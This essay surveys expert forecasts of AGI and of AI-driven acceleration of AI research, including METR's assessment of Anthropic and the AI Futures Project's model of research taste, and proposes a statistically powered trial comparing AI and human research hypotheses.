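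In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as an AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But an AI could meet this definition and still choose worse hypotheses than the best researchers, since choosing hypotheses could fall within the other 10% of a scientist's tasks.

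Several forecasts about narrower tasks have already proved too slow:

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) | Median expert, late 2025: 33% solved by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Median expert, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
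| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Benjamin Todd, 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| An unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | Solved in September 2026 |

The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It is rough because the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The last two rows come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a panel member, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

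All four rows concern work that people or computers can check without a laboratory. The misses are therefore a good reason to distrust forecasts of late success in fields that don't need laboratory tests, and a weaker reason to expect early success in biology. Todd notes that forecasters were about right to expect little effect on economic output or employment so far.

### What would follow if AI matched top researchers

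In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on what would happen if AI matched or beat top human researchers at AI research by 2027. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029.

The survey measured progress by effective compute. If matching a newer model with older methods would take ten times as much computing, effective compute has grown tenfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

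| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than people at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' median but hardly changed the experts'. The experts may have already expected AI to win at such projects, or they may have thought something else, such as computing power for experiments, would limit progress. METR describes the results as only suggestive, because the sample was small and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

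### Faster research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides direct evidence of a smaller acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tracked progress with an index that combines Anthropic's results on many tests, most of which have clear answers.

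The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about test difficulty, and Lorica reports that it falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. Even so, the result surprised some forecasters. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

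METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. His reasoning is that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing for their experiments, and that this computing deserves part of the credit. He uses a model in which

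software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI quadruples the effective amount of labour, software progress speeds up 2.1 times. If research computing also quadruples, progress speeds up four times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the growth in labour from the overall speed-up in progress. Better software is only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to software improvement, and if experiments matter equally, labour must have grown by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

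None of these calculations shows that AI proposes better hypotheses, because "labour" includes writing code as well as choosing what to test. Suppose a company used to test 100 ideas a month, of which 10% worked. With AI writing the code, it tests 250 a month, of which 8% work. It now finds 20 improvements a month instead of 10, so its progress has doubled even though its ideas have become worse.

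Much of the evidence from Anthropic fits this pattern. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 (discussed in Kwa, 2026). Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. A commenter on Kwa's analysis described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

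*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) also cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But an agent can lead a project whose hypothesis came from a person. To show that AI hypotheses were better, Anthropic would have to publish the hit rates for human and AI ideas tested under the same conditions.

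### Research taste in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes research taste in its forecasts. Its model calculates a company's research effort by multiplying the number of experiments the company can run by their average value, which depends on research taste. Research effort makes AI software more efficient, though each further gain takes more effort. More efficient software leads to more capable AI, which has better taste and so raises the average value of later experiments.

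The model measures taste in standard deviations among human researchers. Ignoring an upper limit that matters mainly for AI far beyond the human range, it works roughly like this:

value of an experiment = 3.7^(d/3)

Here d is the number of standard deviations above the median researcher, and each of the median researcher's experiments has a value of 1. For a researcher three standard deviations above the median, roughly the best in a thousand, each experiment is worth 3.7. For an AI at six standard deviations, each would be worth 13.7, or 3.7 times as much as the top researcher's.

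The evidence for this curve is weak. A survey of 12 people roughly supports it within the human range, but nobody knows whether it continues beyond that. The model also averages taste over all of a company's researchers, although the few who set the direction probably matter much more. Tests of research taste have so far measured both how well an agent chooses experiments and how well it learns from the results, so a high value for taste would not show that the agent's first hypotheses were better.

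The project's forecasts have changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August, the group preferred a new way of estimating this date, in which they measure how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate until the speed-up is large enough (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

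The "Superhuman AI Researcher" milestone is closer to the threshold for hypotheses. It is reached when a company would rather have these AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. After the METR assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They calculate that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup that comes five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

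That update depends heavily on METR's guess of 80%, so it is weaker if Tadepalli is right. A company might also prefer AI researchers because they are fast, cheap and numerous, even if their average hypothesis is worse than a leading scientist's.

### Individual forecasts from October and November 2026

Earlier this year, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

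The main reason is that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions". Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability. He adds that testing many ordinary ideas would be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies care whether a change improves training, not whether it leads to a deep theory.

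This is a good argument that AI could speed up AI research without having better hypotheses than people. It supports the forecast about every field much less strongly, because in many fields each test takes weeks.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful that AI can keep improving itself with roughly fixed computing and data, using better ideas in place of more resources. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives this a 10–20% chance of producing an explosive acceleration within three years, because he considers the evidence for such a long feedback loop insufficient. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance of the same acceleration above 50%.

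Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He now expects AGI in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Earlier this year he said three to five.

Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Unlike most tests of AI hypotheses, this one uses one of the best human ideas as its baseline. The training data would also not contain the answer, provided that it included no later text.

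The test has practical problems. Far less text survives from before 1911 than current models are trained on, so the system might fail because it had too little training data. The experimenters would know the answer and might hint at it through their choice of question. They would also have to limit the number of attempts, because a system that wrote 10,000 theories of gravity might produce the right one without being able to recognise it. The test would also provide only one data point. A pass would be impressive, but we could infer little about ordinary hypotheses from a failure, since almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

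### A question that a trial could settle

A forecasting question about hypotheses, like any other threshold, has to specify the measure of performance, the human baseline, and whether to compare average or best ideas. It might read, "Will an AI system's hypotheses beat those of experienced researchers in a trial that meets the conditions below and reports its results by 31 December 2028?"

| Condition | Rule |
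|---|---|
| Field | Training small language models. The organisers write 700 new problems, each with a working training program and a fixed computing budget. |
| Hypothesis | A written change to the program that should reduce its prediction error on hidden data by at least 1%. |
| Human baseline | 700 researchers who have each published at least two papers on training language models. Each gets one problem, 40 hours over two weeks and $6,000, plus $5,000 if their first choice succeeds. They may use AI to search papers and write code, but not to suggest ideas. |
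| AI system | One system, which its developers freeze before the organisers write the problems. Nobody helps it choose ideas. |
| Feedback | Both sides get the same papers and past results, and can run 20 experiments per problem on practice data. |
| Submissions | For each problem, each side submits five hypotheses in order of preference. |
| Random assignment | A computer assigns the problems to researchers at random. After submission, it picks 200 problems for which the organisers test all five hypotheses from each side. For the other 500, they test only the first choices. |
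| Blind execution | An editor puts all the hypotheses into one style. Engineers who do not know the sources carry them out in random order. |
| Outcome | A hypothesis succeeds if the average of five runs meets the 1% target. One that the engineers cannot carry out fails. |
| Rule for average ideas | Compare the hit rates of the 1,000 hypotheses per side from the 200 problems. The AI is better if the 95% confidence interval for its lead is entirely above zero. Otherwise, the two are equal if the interval lies entirely within five percentage points of zero. |
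| Rule for best ideas | Apply the same test to the 700 first choices from each side. |

If nobody completes such a trial, the organisers should cancel the question instead of answering "no". Otherwise, forecasters would mostly be predicting whether anyone pays for the trial.

The two rules can give different answers, because an AI with a low overall hit rate could still win on first choices if it ranks its own ideas well. Since both sides get 20 experiments, the trial measures hypotheses refined with some feedback rather than initial ideas.

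The rule against AI suggestions would be hard to enforce at home, so the researchers might have to work under supervision. Their basic pay alone would be $4.2 million.

### How many hypotheses to test

Suppose that 10% of human hypotheses and 15% of AI hypotheses would succeed. If we tested 100 of each, we would expect 10 human and 15 AI successes, but about one time in six the AI would tie or fall behind by chance.

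The number of hypotheses needed from each side is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two true hit rates. The term in square brackets, divided by n, is the variance of the difference between the observed rates, and the square root of that variance is the standard error. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For an 80% chance of this, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), and squaring 2.8 gives the 7.84 in the formula.

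For 10% and 15%, n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 hypotheses from each side.

| Human hit rate | AI hit rate | Hypotheses needed from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 10% | 15% | About 680 |
| 10% | 11% | About 14,700 |
| 1% | 1.5% | About 7,700 |

The model question uses 1,000 hypotheses for the average rule because hypotheses about the same problem are likely to succeed or fail together, as some training programs have more room for improvement than others. If the correlation within each group of five is 0.05, 1,000 hypotheses provide about as much information as 830 independent ones. That is also enough to test for equality, which would take about 760 if both hit rates were 10%.

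Comparing the best ideas requires a larger trial because each problem yields only one first choice from each side. Under the average rule, 200 researchers supply 1,000 hypotheses per side, but 680 first choices require 680 researchers. With only 200, the organisers could reliably distinguish 10% from 20%, but not 10% from 15%.

The trial needs even more ideas if "best" means an exceptional result instead of a first choice. If 1% of human ideas and 1.5% of AI ideas are exceptional, it needs about 7,700 ideas from each side, 11 times as many as for rates of 10% and 15%. Comparing the single best result out of every 100 is harder still, because 100 tests then produce only one data point. If quality is normally distributed, detecting a given gap between those best results takes about 18 times as many tests as detecting the same gap between averages.

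The model question requires 3,000 tests in total, which is practical for small language models. At $50,000 per test, as in the earlier invented example, the same design would cost $150 million. A drug laboratory could afford to test a cruder question, such as whether AI hypotheses succeed twice as often as human ones. If the true success rates were 20% for AI hypotheses and 10% for human ones, that would take about 400 tests and cost $20 million.
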